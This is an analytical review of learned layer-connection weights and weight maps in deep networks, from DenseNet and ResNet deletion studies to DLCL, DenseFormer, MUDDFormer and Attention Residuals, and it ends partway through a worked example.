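*CondenseNet* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used the heat map's measure to prune a network, removing the incoming features with the smallest average absolute weights. Removing half the weights in the filters that read the concatenated features hardly reduced accuracy, though the network kept training after the cuts and so could adapt to them. No variant removed random or large weights for comparison, so the experiment shows that the network had spare connections, but not that weight size was the best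 way to find them. Three training runs gave similar maps at the level of whole layers, although the detailed connections differed.

### Deleting layers from ResNets

An ordinary residual network, or ResNet, has no learned connection weights to map. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) instead trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and removed one of its 54 residual blocks at a time, leaving the skip connection in place. Removing most blocks hardly changed the error, though removing one that shrinks the image raised it modestly. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

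Deleting a block sets its column in the all-ones matrix to zero, so the network could still work without most of the columns in this completely dense map when they were removed one at a time.

Veit and colleagues explained this by expanding the sum. For two blocks,

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))$$

A signal can go through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" compares the network to an ensemble, a group of models that vote, which gets gradually worse as it loses members. The network's error also rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted at random. Deleting almost any single block had little effect on the error, but deleting ten raised it from about 6% to about 20%.

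The path count is only partly literal, because $F_2$ is non-linear and its output doesn't split into one part due to $h_0$ and another due to $F_1$. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes several later attempts to make the ensemble view more mathematically rigorous.

Veit and colleagues also measured the gradient along individual paths. It shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path, and almost all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which are 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that most of the active paths were about that length. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% with ordinary training. Long paths are evidently unnecessary for training, but all 54 blocks may still be needed, since each was active in some batches.

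### Layers as successive refinements

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that the blocks between two changes of image size all work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate, and the rest improve it. If one block is missing, the next still receives an estimate of the same features, only a slightly poorer one. This would explain how a block can keep working when its input changes, which the ensemble view doesn't explain. It would also explain why the blocks that change the image size matter more, because a new set of features starts there.

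They made the idea precise by requiring each estimate to be right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0$$

where $a_k$ is the value of a feature after block $k$ and $A$ is the value it is converging to. In a 50-layer ResNet, measured on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The last stage underestimated its final values.

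This is fairly weak evidence. If $A$ is the output of the last block in the stage and each block adds an independent random step with an average of zero, the average error would still be zero and the spread would shrink as fewer steps remained, even if no block improved the estimate. Batch normalisation, which these networks use, also tends to keep the average update near zero, as Greff and colleagues acknowledge.

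Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, ran a more demanding test. If an update is small, it changes the loss (the error that training minimises) by approximately

$$F(h) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

so an update that points against the gradient reduces the loss. Random steps would show no consistent direction. The measured updates pointed against the gradient in all blocks, and most clearly in the later ones.

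In two ResNets with few other layers on the main path, the first blocks made large changes, up to twice the length of the incoming state, and removing them was catastrophic. Most later blocks made small changes and could be removed with little effect. In the 110-layer ResNet, removing any single block had no drastic effect. Refinement therefore describes the later blocks well, but early blocks can build features that the rest of the network cannot replace.

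### Reuse or refinement

The two accounts make different predictions about order. A late layer that relies on one particular early feature should fail if that feature arrives too late, whereas small corrections to a shared estimate should survive some shuffling. Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks in a trained ResNet, and the error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. That favours refinement for ResNets, though the order clearly mattered to some extent. (Researchers have since skipped and swapped layers in language models too.)

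It reveals little about DenseNet, where a layer can't alter an earlier feature and can only add a new version beside it. Refinement there would produce large weights on recent sources and small ones on the versions they replaced, much like the decline with distance that Zhu and colleagues saw. Reuse would produce large weights on distant sources, and the heat map has some of those too. But these don't establish reuse, because the map doesn't show whether a later source contains the same information as the early one.

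Closing highway gates can't distinguish the accounts either, because it shows that a layer is useful but not whether it adds a feature or improves an existing one. Deletion tests also average over pictures, so a block that is essential for one picture in a hundred would barely change the overall error. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the last blocks of the 110-layer ResNet corrected many narrow misclassifications, though overall accuracy hardly changed. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) examines whether residual updates act as sparse units, with different inputs using different units.

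None of these experiments included the most direct test of the heat map, which would be to cut single connections in a trained DenseNet, without retraining it, and compare the loss in performance with the map's colours.

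## A 30-layer translation encoder: dense early rows, sparse late rows

In 2019, Wang and colleagues published a weight map of a translation encoder whose early rows were dense and whose late rows were mostly blank. They concluded that the first layers of a deep network have too little information and must use everything computed so far. Their paper is the source of the dense-then-sparse reading of weight maps. Their design learns one weight for each pair of layers, so the map is more direct than DenseNet's, which averaged over filters. The conclusion is harder to accept because an ordinary 20-layer encoder without the extra connections translated just as well as one that had them.

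### Mixing layers at the top

Earlier language systems learned weights only for a final mixture of layers. ELMo, a 2018 model that produces word vectors for other systems, mixes its layers' outputs using softmax weights. Transparent attention, from the same year, applies the idea to translation. Each layer of the decoder, which writes the translation, receives its own weighted mixture of the encoder layers' outputs. This made it possible to train a 16-layer encoder when ordinary encoders were hard to train beyond 12 layers.

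These weights show which depths are useful to the component that takes the stack's output, but not how layers inside the stack use one another, because the mixing starts only after the last layer has run. Some translation models connected each layer to all earlier ones, but with fixed, equal weights. Wang and colleagues learned a separate weight for every pair of layers. A 30-layer encoder then has 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 weights feeding its layers, compared with about 180 for transparent attention with a six-layer decoder.

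### Layers as steps of a numerical method

The design borrows from numerical methods for differential equations. Such an equation gives the rate $f(y)$ at which a quantity $y$ changes, and a numerical method follows the quantity in steps of length $h$. Euler's method uses only the current rate:

$$y_{n+1} = y_n + h\,f(y_n)$$

With $h = 1$ this has the form of a residual layer, where $f$ computes the update, as *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains. A multi-step method also reuses earlier steps. The two-step Adams–Bashforth method, for example, is

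$$y_{n+1} = y_n + h\left(\tfrac{3}{2} f(y_n) - \tfrac{1}{2} f(y_{n-1})\right)$$

A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its current size reaches 1.1052 after one step of 0.1 and 1.2214 after two. Given the value 1.1052, Euler's method predicts 1.2157 for the second step and the two-step method predicts 1.2209, so the error falls from 0.0057 to 0.0005. The older rate helps even though its weight is negative, because comparing the two rates shows how fast the rate is changing.

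Wang and colleagues argued that ordinary residual networks share the weakness of Euler's method. Each layer reads only the latest state, so a very deep network may "forget" what its early layers computed. Their remedy, dynamic linear combination of layers (DLCL), forms the input of layer $l+1$ from all earlier states:

$$x_{l+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{l} W_k^{(l+1)}\,\mathrm{LN}(y_k)$$

Here $y_0$ is the embedding, $y_k$ is the state after layer $k$, and $W_k^{(l+1)}$ is the connection weight. Layer $l+1$ runs its attention and feed-forward sublayers on this mixture with the usual residual additions, and the result, $y_{l+1}$, becomes a source for later layers. The decoder works the same way. A post-norm version sums the unnormalised states and then normalises the total.

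The analogy is loose. Mathematicians derive the coefficients of a multi-step method so that errors cancel, and they usually keep only a few past steps, whereas DLCL learns its weights and keeps every step. Each layer also has its own parameters, while Euler's method applies the same function throughout. The analogy is therefore a reason to try the extra connections, but it can't be used to predict which ones will get large weights.

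Later papers don't always describe the same DLCL weight matrix. The original method takes a weighted sum of states, but *ODE Transformer* (2021), which classes DLCL as a multi-step Euler method, writes it as the embedding plus a weighted sum of updates.

### Fixed weights with a misleading name

DLCL's weights are ordinary trained parameters, despite the word "dynamic" in its name, and the encoder applies the same 465 values to every token in every sentence. The weight on a given layer's output changes only from one receiving layer to the next, as shown down each column of the map.

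Other papers use "dynamic" differently. *Dynamic Layer Aggregation for Neural Machine Translation with Routing-by-Agreement* (2019) calls a combination static if its weights are the same for every input, and dynamic only if a small network computes the weights from the layer outputs. *DeepCrossAttention* (Heddes, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also uses "dynamic" for input-dependent weights. DLCL would be static under both papers' terminology.

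### Gains from depth and gains from connections

The English–German results compare models that differ in depth, width and connections. All the models in this table are pre-norm, with six decoder layers.

| Model | Encoder layers | Parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 62 million | 27.1 |
| Ordinary, wide | 6 | 211 million | 28.7 |
| Ordinary, deep | 20 | 106 million | 28.9 |
| DLCL | 6 | 62 million | 27.3 |
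| DLCL, deep | 30 | 137 million | 29.3 |

The 30-layer DLCL model beat the wide model by 0.6 points with about two-thirds of the parameters. But most of the DLCL model's 2.2-point gain over the six-layer baseline comes from depth, since the ordinary 20-layer model gained 1.8 points. The learned connections and the ten extra layers together account for only the remaining 0.4 points. With six layers, the connections added 0.2 points. *ODE Transformer* (2022) likewise describes DLCL as only a modest improvement on a shallow baseline.

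The connections seem to have helped more with training very deep encoders. The ordinary pre-norm encoder performed best at 20 layers and got worse beyond that, while DLCL kept improving up to about 30. With post-norm, the ordinary 20-layer encoder had failed to train, but a 25-layer DLCL encoder scored 29.2. Wang and colleagues found that the gradient in the lowest layers of the failed network was close to zero, so the extra connections probably helped by giving the gradient shorter routes. A connection can help training in this way even if the finished network makes little use of the values it carries.

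Chinese–English translation gives a cleaner comparison, because both designs did best with 25 layers and had 144 million parameters each. DLCL averaged 52.11 BLEU over three test sets, and the ordinary encoder averaged 51.68.

*The NiuTrans Machine Translation Systems for WMT19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how an overlapping team used DLCL in a translation competition. Their 25-layer English–Chinese model scored 43.9 on the previous year's test, against 43.2 for a wide model. But the deeper model also encoded word positions differently, so the gain can't be credited to the connections alone.

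### Learned weights against equal ones

Wang and colleagues tested whether learning the connection weights mattered by comparing 20-layer English–German encoders with learned weights to ones with constant weights. The table also includes their ordinary 20-layer encoder.

| How a layer's input is formed | States normalised first | States not normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 28.80 | 28.67 |
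| Equal average | 28.51 | 28.23 |
| Every weight 1 | 28.22 | not reported |
| Latest state only (ordinary encoder) | not reported | 28.9 |

With every weight at 1, the encoder differs from an ordinary residual network because DLCL's columns are states, and adding up all the states counts the embedding and early updates many times. Without normalisation, each layer's input would be twice the previous layer's input plus one update, so by layer 20 the embedding would have a weight of $2^{19}$, or 524,288. Normalising the states prevents this growth, but each new update is still added to a sum of many vectors and may barely change it.

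Averaging weights all sources equally, as weights of one do, but divides the sum by roughly the number of sources. The 0.29-point difference between these two encoders therefore comes from the overall size of the mixture relative to the update added to it. Learning the weights gained another 0.29 points over averaging, so half the advantage of learned weights over weights of one is available without favouring any source. Some of the other half may also come from size, because learned weights can make a whole row larger or smaller.

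Removing the normalisation lowered the averaging encoder's score by 0.28 points but the learned encoder's by only 0.13. A likely reason is that learned weights can shrink the contribution of states with large norms, partly replacing the normalisation. In that case, some of the variation in a row of weights would reflect the sizes of the sources rather than their usefulness.

The ordinary encoder is the most informative comparison for the map. Its map has only one entry per row when the columns are states, yet it scored 28.9, as high as the best DLCL encoder of the same depth. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the paper doesn't give the spread between runs, so a difference of 0.1 means little. The equal-weight encoders show only that learned weights are better than two poor ways of connecting all the layers, not that a 20-layer encoder needs the extra connections.

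Wang and colleagues describe the ordinary residual network as a special case of DLCL, with a weight of 1 on the latest state and 0 on the rest. But with the added normalisation, those weights would rescale the running sum after every layer, much as post-norm does. An ordinary pre-norm encoder doesn't do this, so the pre-norm DLCL encoder can't become one just by learning a sparse matrix. Some of the DLCL encoder's extra connections may be making up for the rescaling.

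### Inside the map

The published map shows the weights of one 30-layer pre-norm model, with small values hidden. Early rows are dense and later rows become sparser. Most of the large weights are near the right-hand edge of the triangle, where each layer takes input from the layers just before it.

The cut-off alone could make the later rows look sparser, but it could not produce the large weights near the edge. Any weight still shown in row 30 is at least 0.1, three times what each source would have in an equal average. The network therefore does weight recent layers more heavily.

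It also takes fewer connections to make a row look dense near the top of the triangle. Layer 3 has only three sources, so three connections fill its row. Layer 28 could have six visible connections and still look nearly empty. A denser row therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer draws on more sources.

Wang and colleagues also plot the column for layer 10 separately, to show that later layers give its output different weights. In older designs with equal fixed weights, the column would be constant. But a changing column is weaker evidence of specialisation when compared with their averaging encoder. Extended to 30 layers, that encoder's rule would give layer 10's output a weight of about 0.083 in layer 11 and 0.032 in layer 30, even though no layer treats that output as special. A weight that rises again after falling, or that stands out from its neighbours in the same row, would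 point to specialisation.

The paper also shows a map for the six-layer decoder next to the encoder's, but doesn't discuss it separately. The decoder's map could serve as a check on the cut-off, because equal shares among six or fewer sources never fall below 0.1. If its later rows are also sparse, something besides the number of sources must be responsible. But the decoder has only 21 such weights, so a pattern there could easily be accidental. Each decoder layer also receives the final encoder output through a separate attention sublayer, and the map has no column for that output.

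### Do early layers lack information?

The paper attributes the dense early rows to "insufficient information at the beginning of the network". This is plausible up to a point, since an embedding represents a word on its own and each attention sublayer adds information from the rest of the sentence. The first layers therefore have less context than later ones.

However, the extra connections can't supply the missing context, because every older source available to layer 4 has taken in less context than the latest state. Older sources can only restore details that the latest state has lost or diluted, such as the exact identity of the word. If that were their main use, late layers should need them most, because the state has had more chances to lose detail by then.

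Wang and colleagues added DLCL's connections because very deep networks have no easy access to features from their lower layers, which leads to the same prediction. In the map, however, the deep layers put most of their large weights on nearby sources, while the early layers, which have hardly any distant sources, use nearly all of their available sources. The network may have needed fewer long connections than its designers expected. It may also get old information through recent states, which contain earlier mixtures.

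The ordinary 20-layer encoder also casts doubt on the claim that full use of earlier layers is "necessary", because it performed as well as DLCL even though its early layers had no direct connections to older states. This result may not extend to the 30-layer model in the map, since ordinary encoders got worse beyond 20 layers in these experiments. But a year later, in *Very Deep Transformers for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Duh and colleagues (2020) trained standard transformers with up to 60 encoder layers by changing how the parameters are initialised. Their best English–German score was 30.1. Encoders twice as deep as the mapped one can therefore train well without learned connections between all their layers.

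The weights' starting values could also explain the pattern, but neither the paper nor *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation on Fairseq*, the guide to the released code, gives them. If each row started as an equal average, the early rows would have been dense and the late rows blank before training began, and only departures from that pattern would be informative. If each row started with a 1 on the latest state and 0 elsewhere, training would have produced the dense early rows, which would strengthen the paper's interpretation. If every weight started at 1, training would have produced the blank late rows instead.

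Training could have moved the weights far from any of these starting points. Adam, the optimiser used here, typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in each update. Over the 50,000 updates of the schedule for deep models, the learning rates add up to about 65, while the weights are mostly around 1 or smaller. A weight that stayed near its starting value probably did so because changing it made little consistent difference to the loss. If the early rows are dense only because the weights were initialised to average earlier layers, their density would suggest that these weights had little effect on the loss, more than that the network needs the connections. Printing the same map for the untrained network would show whether the density was there from the start.

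The layers may also really specialise, with early layers combining several stages of processing and late layers refining the latest one, much as the refinement account of image networks would suggest. The map alone can't distinguish this from the other explanations. The constant-weight comparison can't either, because it changed all the weights at once, used a 20-layer model rather than the 30-layer one, and retrained the network each time.

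Wang and colleagues did not remove individual connections from the trained 30-layer encoder. A direct test of their explanation would cut equal numbers of older connections from early and late rows, without retraining, and compare the loss in BLEU. If early layers depend on everything before them, cutting their connections should lower BLEU more. A separate test should set all the hidden entries to zero together, because twenty-five weights of 0.05 with the same sign add up to 1.25 and could matter as a group even if no single one does.

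## DenseFormer: small weights that matter

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Pagliardini and colleagues removed connections from a trained network. Their DenseFormer got much worse when they removed more than about 15% of its connection weights, starting with the smallest. But a DenseFormer trained from the start with only 5% of the connections did almost as well as the full design, so the two results seem contradictory.

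DenseFormer now matters mainly as a starting point for later designs. *DAGFormer* (2026) groups it with ELMo and transparent attention, whose weights are also the same for every input. Xiao and colleagues treat DenseFormer's formula as the simplest case of their own design, MUDDFormer, and make the weights depend on the token. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that uses a version of MUDDFormer's connections.

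### Starting from a standard transformer

After each block, DenseFormer replaces the running sum with a weighted sum of all the states so far, including the embedding. The paper calls the operation a depth-weighted average, but the weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

A 72-block model has 2,700 connection weights. The 48-block model has 1,224, or about one in 300,000 of its 378 million parameters. Applying these weights takes more time than their number suggests, because each one multiplies a whole vector for every token. At 48 blocks, the full design processes text 22% more slowly than a standard transformer.

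The weights start as an identity matrix, so the untrained network is identical to a standard transformer. Any non-zero weight off the diagonal must therefore come from training. The diagonal weights are less informative because they started at 1.

### How much the connections help

The main models trained on web pages for 40,000 updates of about 100,000 tokens each, or 4.1 billion tokens in all. The perplexities below are averages over three seeds.

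| Model | Blocks | Perplexity | Batches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48 | 18.61 | 5.94 |
| Standard, rescaled skips | 48 | 18.45 | 5.72 |
| DenseFormer | 48 | 17.84 | 4.65 |
| Standard | 64 | 17.94 | 4.57 |
| Standard | 72 | 17.82 | 4.08 |
| DenseFormer | 72 | 17.12 | 2.93 |
| Standard | 90 | 17.44 | 3.32 |

The 48-block DenseFormer matches a standard transformer with 72 blocks and 45% more parameters. Its advantage over a 64-block standard model, which runs at the same speed, is only 0.10.

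DenseFormer's diagonal weights can shrink or enlarge the running sum relative to the next update, which might help even if the older states were useless. As a control, Pagliardini and colleagues gave each skip connection in a standard transformer its own learned scaling factor. This lowered perplexity by 0.16, compared with 0.77 for DenseFormer. With smaller batches, the rescaled model did no better than the standard one (23.78 against 23.67), while DenseFormer reached 22.61. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from access to earlier states. The case for the extra connections is stronger here than in the translation experiments.

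Access to earlier states may help because the residual stream is too narrow to carry everything that later blocks could use. If so, wider models should gain less. In 24-block models, DenseFormer lowered perplexity by 0.92 (3.0%) at a width of 384 numbers per token, by 0.39 (1.6%) at 768 and by 0.32 (1.5%) at 1,536. The trend fits the explanation, but nearly all of the decline in percentage gain occurs between widths of 384 and 768.

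The gain may not carry over to larger models. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, retested DenseFormer in a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048. It averaged 48.1% over twelve tasks, compared with 48.3% for the standard model. The difference is about one standard deviation between seeds, so the experiment found no effect. But it measured task scores, not perplexity, and a 1.5% improvement in perplexity could easily be too small to affect those scores noticeably. The model was also wide and fairly shallow, and DenseFormer's own results predict a small gain for such models.

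### Three patterns in the map

The published maps show weights averaged over three seeds for models with 48 and 72 blocks. The colour scale is roughly logarithmic on both sides of zero, so the step from 0.05 to 0.135 takes up about as much of the scale as the step from 0.368 to 1. A weight of 0.05 is visible on these maps but would not have been on the translation map.

The weights on the diagonal are large, as are those on the few blocks just before it. The embedding's column also stands out along most of its length, with weights that are positive in early rows and negative in late rows. Neighbouring blocks near the output put large weights on one another's states, forming a dense triangle in the lower right corner that Pagliardini and colleagues call an aggregation block. Most of the remaining weights are small.

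The patterns are similar at both depths and with smaller batches, and they form within the first 5,000 updates, so they are unlikely to be accidents of a single run. But training might reliably produce them because they are the easiest solution to reach when starting from an identity matrix, even if other solutions work just as well.

### Do late layers remove the current token?

The column for the embedding has the clearest proposed explanation. A language model's residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that early blocks use the information in the embedding and that late blocks subtract it so that it doesn't interfere with the prediction.

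Subtracting the current token's embedding could help because DenseFormer's published code uses the same table of vectors to read tokens in and to score candidates for the next token. A candidate's score is the dot product of its vector with the normalised final state. Any trace of the current token's embedding in that state therefore raises the score for repeating the token, and text seldom repeats a token immediately.

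A mixture can still contain the embedding despite the negative weights, because later states also contain it and the total can stay positive. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore measured the cosine similarity between each mixture and the token's embedding, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In DenseFormer, the similarity stayed relatively high through the early blocks and dropped towards the end, as they had predicted. In the standard transformer, it dropped very early and remained low.

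The timing supports their account of DenseFormer, but the standard transformer also ends with little of the embedding's direction in its state, even though it has no negative connection weights. Subtracting the embedding directly is evidently not the only way to get this result. Even DenseFormer's highest similarities are only around 0.2, which means about 4% of the mixture's squared length lies along the embedding.

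A falling cosine also doesn't require subtraction. If the embedding has length 1 and the network adds 24 updates of length 1, at right angles to it and to one another, the cosine falls to 0.2. After 99 such updates it is 0.1, although none of the embedding has been subtracted. A more direct test would set only the late negative weights to zero and check whether the model starts to repeat the current token more often.

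Pagliardini and colleagues also suspect that subtraction is important to DenseFormer as a whole. They compared it with ELC-BERT, a 2023 model whose softmax weights on earlier layers can't be negative. ELC-BERT was ahead for roughly the first 1,200 updates but finished about level with the standard transformer. Its weights must also sum to one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having no negative weights from the effect of the fixed total. Training DenseFormer with its weights held at or above zero would separate the two.

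### Cutting weights from a trained network

Most of the weights are small, but the network needs many of them. Pagliardini and colleagues took a trained 48-block model, set weights to zero starting with the smallest in absolute value, and measured perplexity without further training. Removing up to about 15% of the weights, or roughly 180 of the 1,224, did little harm, but removing more made perplexity rise steeply.

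So a network can depend on connections in the parts of a map that look blank. Part of the reason is probably that each state contains most of what the previous one did, so many small weights with the same sign add up on whatever the states have in common.

The test shows that the small weights matter as a group, but not that each one matters. It also ranks the weights by size without correcting for the lengths of the states they multiply. Ranking the connections by the length of the weighted vector might have allowed more cuts before perplexity rose. And without a comparison that cuts the same number of random weights, it's hard to say how well a weight's size predicts its importance. Small weights could be far safer to remove than average ones, even if removing many of them raises perplexity.

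### Training without the connections

DenseFormer also has sparse versions, trained from the start without most of the connections. One mixes after every fifth block, and each mixture uses every fourth state, counting back from the latest. Another mixes after every block but uses every twelfth state. Pagliardini and colleagues compared these with two designs based on the large weights in the map. One keeps the last four blocks and the embedding, and the other has a single mixture after the final block. All the models have 48 blocks.

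| Connections available in training | Share missing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 17.84 |
| Every fourth state, after every fifth block | 95% | 17.87 |
| Every twelfth state, after every block | 92% | 17.96 |
| Last four blocks and the embedding | 84% | 18.28 |
| All states, after the final block only | 96% | 18.33 |
| Latest state only (standard) | – | 18.61 |

The version with 95% of its connections missing has only 62 connection weights but keeps 96% of the full design's advantage over the standard transformer. An even sparser version, which mixes only after blocks 20 and 40, has 17 weights and still beat the standard transformer.

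These sparse networks lack much of what stands out in the full map. In the 62-weight version, only the mixtures after blocks 20 and 40 can read the embedding directly, so nearly the whole embedding column is missing. Only two of the last nine blocks are followed by a mixture, and the final block is not one of them, so most of the dense triangle is missing too. In the version that reads every twelfth state, the first eleven mixtures contain only the latest state. This counts against the idea that early layers need everything computed before them, at least in a language model.

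The design based on the map's large weights did much worse than a regular grid that ignored the map. Keeping the last four blocks and the embedding leaves about three times as many connections as the 62-weight version but preserves only 43% of the advantage. The order was the same with smaller batches: 22.91 for every twelfth state, 23.23 for the last four blocks and the embedding, and 23.45 for the single final mixture.

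A likely explanation is that the last few states are nearly identical, while a state from twelve blocks back contains something that the current one has lost or diluted. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in DenseNet, where connections at exponentially growing distances preserved most of the accuracy. The failure of the two map-based designs is better evidence that some distant connections are important than that small weights are. Pagliardini and colleagues read it as more evidence for small weights, but if each small weight in the full network had been essential to training, the 62-weight version could not have come within 0.03 of it.

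### Redundant after training, unnecessary for training

The pruning and sparse training results are compatible because the two experiments test different things. Sparse training shows that most of DenseFormer's connections are unnecessary for training, since a new network that never had them can perform about as well. Pruning shows that, as a group, they are not redundant after training, since removing them from a finished network noticeably hurts its performance.

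This happens because the other parameters adapt to the connections. Suppose the input to block 30 includes the state after block 5 with a small negative weight. During training, block 30 adapts to inputs with this component removed, and later blocks adapt to what block 30 produces. Removing the connection after training gives all these blocks inputs they were not trained on. In a network that never had the connection, an earlier block can learn to add the same correction to the running sum, or block 30 can learn to ignore the component. The two networks may perform equally well even though their parameters are not interchangeable.

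Another experiment shows how early this adaptation happens. Pagliardini and colleagues trained the 62-weight version as a standard transformer before letting its connection weights change. With no delay, it reached a perplexity of 17.87. Delaying the change by 1,000 updates, 2.5% of the training run, raised this to 17.99. A delay of 10,000 updates raised it to 18.23, removing about half of the advantage, and a delay of 30,000 raised it to 18.40.

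The weights need only about 5,000 updates to reach their usual pattern, so even the network with the longest delay should have had enough updates left. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network had already settled into a solution that made little use of the connections. The learning rate also falls during training, so weights that start late change less and more slowly. The researchers acknowledge that a better schedule might recover some of the lost performance.

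The delayed networks also show that the benefit depends on when the connections become available. A network can fail to benefit from a connection added late, even if the same connection would have helped from the start. A connection could also be safe to remove after training even though it helped in the first thousand updates by giving the gradient a shorter route.

Redundancy after training is the kind that matters for shrinking an existing model, though further training after pruning, as in CondenseNet, may make a large difference. Pagliardini and colleagues did not retrain after pruning. Retraining would show how much of the damage came from lost information and how much from parameters that no longer fitted their inputs.

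### Two maps that seem to disagree

The translation encoder's map is dense in its early rows and sparse in its late ones, while DenseFormer's is densest near the output. The networks and the drawings differ in too many ways to compare the maps directly, but the two patterns can't both be general rules about depth.

| | Translation encoder | DenseFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Represent a sentence for a decoder | Predict the next token |
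| Depth | 30 layers | 48 or 72 blocks |
| Sources | Normalised states | States as they are |
| Starting weights | Unknown | Identity matrix |
| Weights hidden | Below 0.1, or below 5% of the row's largest | None mentioned |
| Networks shown | One | Average of three |

The task alone could explain part of the difference. An encoder's final states have to preserve the words of the sentence, because the decoder needs them to write the translation. A language model has to turn each token's state into a prediction of a different token, which an encoder doesn't do, and its last few blocks may need to combine several earlier results to make that prediction.

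Because DenseFormer's states are not normalised, the large weights in its dense triangle could be even more dominant than they look, or less.

The drawings also exaggerate the contrast between the two maps. DenseFormer's map has no cut-off, and applying the translation map's threshold of 0.1 would blank out most of it, probably leaving the diagonal with its close neighbours, parts of the embedding column and the triangle. The first rows would look dense and the middle rows sparse, and up to that point the two maps might look rather similar. In both, the late layers give their largest weights mostly to recent sources. The maps would clearly differ only in the last few blocks, where DenseFormer's rows fill up again.

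Neither dense region has proved essential for training a good network. An ordinary 20-layer encoder matched the translation design without any direct connections to older states, and the 62-weight DenseFormer came close to the full design with most of its triangle missing. We don't yet know whether the finished networks rely on these regions more than on the rest of the map. Pagliardini and colleagues pruned the smallest weights wherever they occurred, so their test can't distinguish early rows from late ones, and the large weights in the triangle would have been among the last removed.

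## Weights that change with the input

DenseFormer applies the same connection weights to every token. MUDDFormer and Attention Residuals compute new weights for each token, so a map of either network's weights is an average over the sampled tokens. MUDDFormer's weights depend on the token's latest state and can take any value, while those in Attention Residuals depend on the contents of the sources and pass through a softmax. A near-zero cell therefore means different things in the two maps.

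### Four mixtures per layer

Xiao and colleagues compute the row of weights after layer $i$ from the token's latest state $X_i$:

$$A_i = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X_i)\,W_1\big)\,W_2 + a_i$$

The row $a_i$ contains the fixed weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and GELU is a non-linear function. Training starts with $W_2$ at zero and fixed weights of 1 on the latest state and 0 elsewhere, which makes the untrained network a standard transformer. The network calculates the weights on the older states without using those states as input.

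MUDDFormer repeats this for each of the queries, keys, values and residual stream. A standard layer takes all four from one vector. Attention compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to decide which tokens to draw on, then mixes their values. The perplexities below are for models with 405 million parameters.

| Connection weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (standard transformer) | 11.68 |
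| Fixed, one mixture (DenseFormer) | 11.44 |
| Fixed, four mixtures | 11.27 |
| Per token, one mixture | 11.09 |
| Per token, four mixtures | 10.83 |
| Per token, four mixtures, wider late feed-forward sublayers | 10.77 |

With one mixture, fixed weights had lowered perplexity by 0.24, and letting them vary by token lowered it by another 0.35. Xiao and colleagues also trained versions in which one of the four inputs went back to an ordinary connection. Perplexity rose from 10.77 to 10.89 without the query mixture, 10.90 without the key mixture, 11.05 without the value mixture and 11.14 without the residual mixture. They describe the value input as benefiting most, but these results support that only among the three attention inputs.

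The published maps of means and standard deviations, rescaled for source length, come from a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters. The four inputs have visibly different patterns. The clearest feature is in the value maps, where most layers have a large weight on the state after layer 1, and that weight varies more between tokens than the others. The rescaling makes this finding more convincing because states usually get longer with depth, so correcting for length would make early sources look weaker.

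Xiao and colleagues interpret this column as a long-range channel from the bottom of the network to attention in the upper layers. In a standard transformer, a token can pass its word's identity to later tokens only if it survives in the token's residual stream, which every layer adds to. With a separate value mixture, other tokens can read the token's state from after layer 1 when they attend to it in layer 25. The word's identity is still fairly undiluted in that early state, and the token's own residual stream can meanwhile turn into a prediction of the next word.

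Two other results fit this account. In the later layers of the standard model, the inputs of neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity above 0.97, while MUDDFormer's inputs stayed more distinct, especially the values. Xiao and colleagues also found that a version that could read only the embedding and the last eight states had a worse trade-off between speed and perplexity than one with regularly spaced connections. A window of eight removes the connections from layer 1 to every layer above the ninth, but it also removes many others. No experiment removed only the connections from layer 1, so their share of the benefit is unknown.

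### Attention across depth

*Attention Residuals* replaces the running sum with a softmax-weighted mixture. Write $v_0$ for the embedding, $v_i$ for the update from sublayer $i$, and $w_l$ for a learned vector called the query of sublayer $l$. The input to sublayer $l$ is

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

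The network scales each source to a standard size to get its key. The source's score is the dot product of its key with the query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The network then uses these weights to add up the unscaled sources. The sublayer normalises this mixture and computes an update from it, which becomes a new source for all later layers.

The sources are therefore updates, as they are in *Depth Memory* and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026). Each update appears in only one source, so its share is already the total weight on it, and the map doesn't need the kind of conversion that DenseFormer's does.

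Take a sublayer with four sources and, to keep the arithmetic short, vectors of only two numbers. Let its query be (0.8, 0.3).

| Source | Vector | Key | Score | Exponential | Share | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
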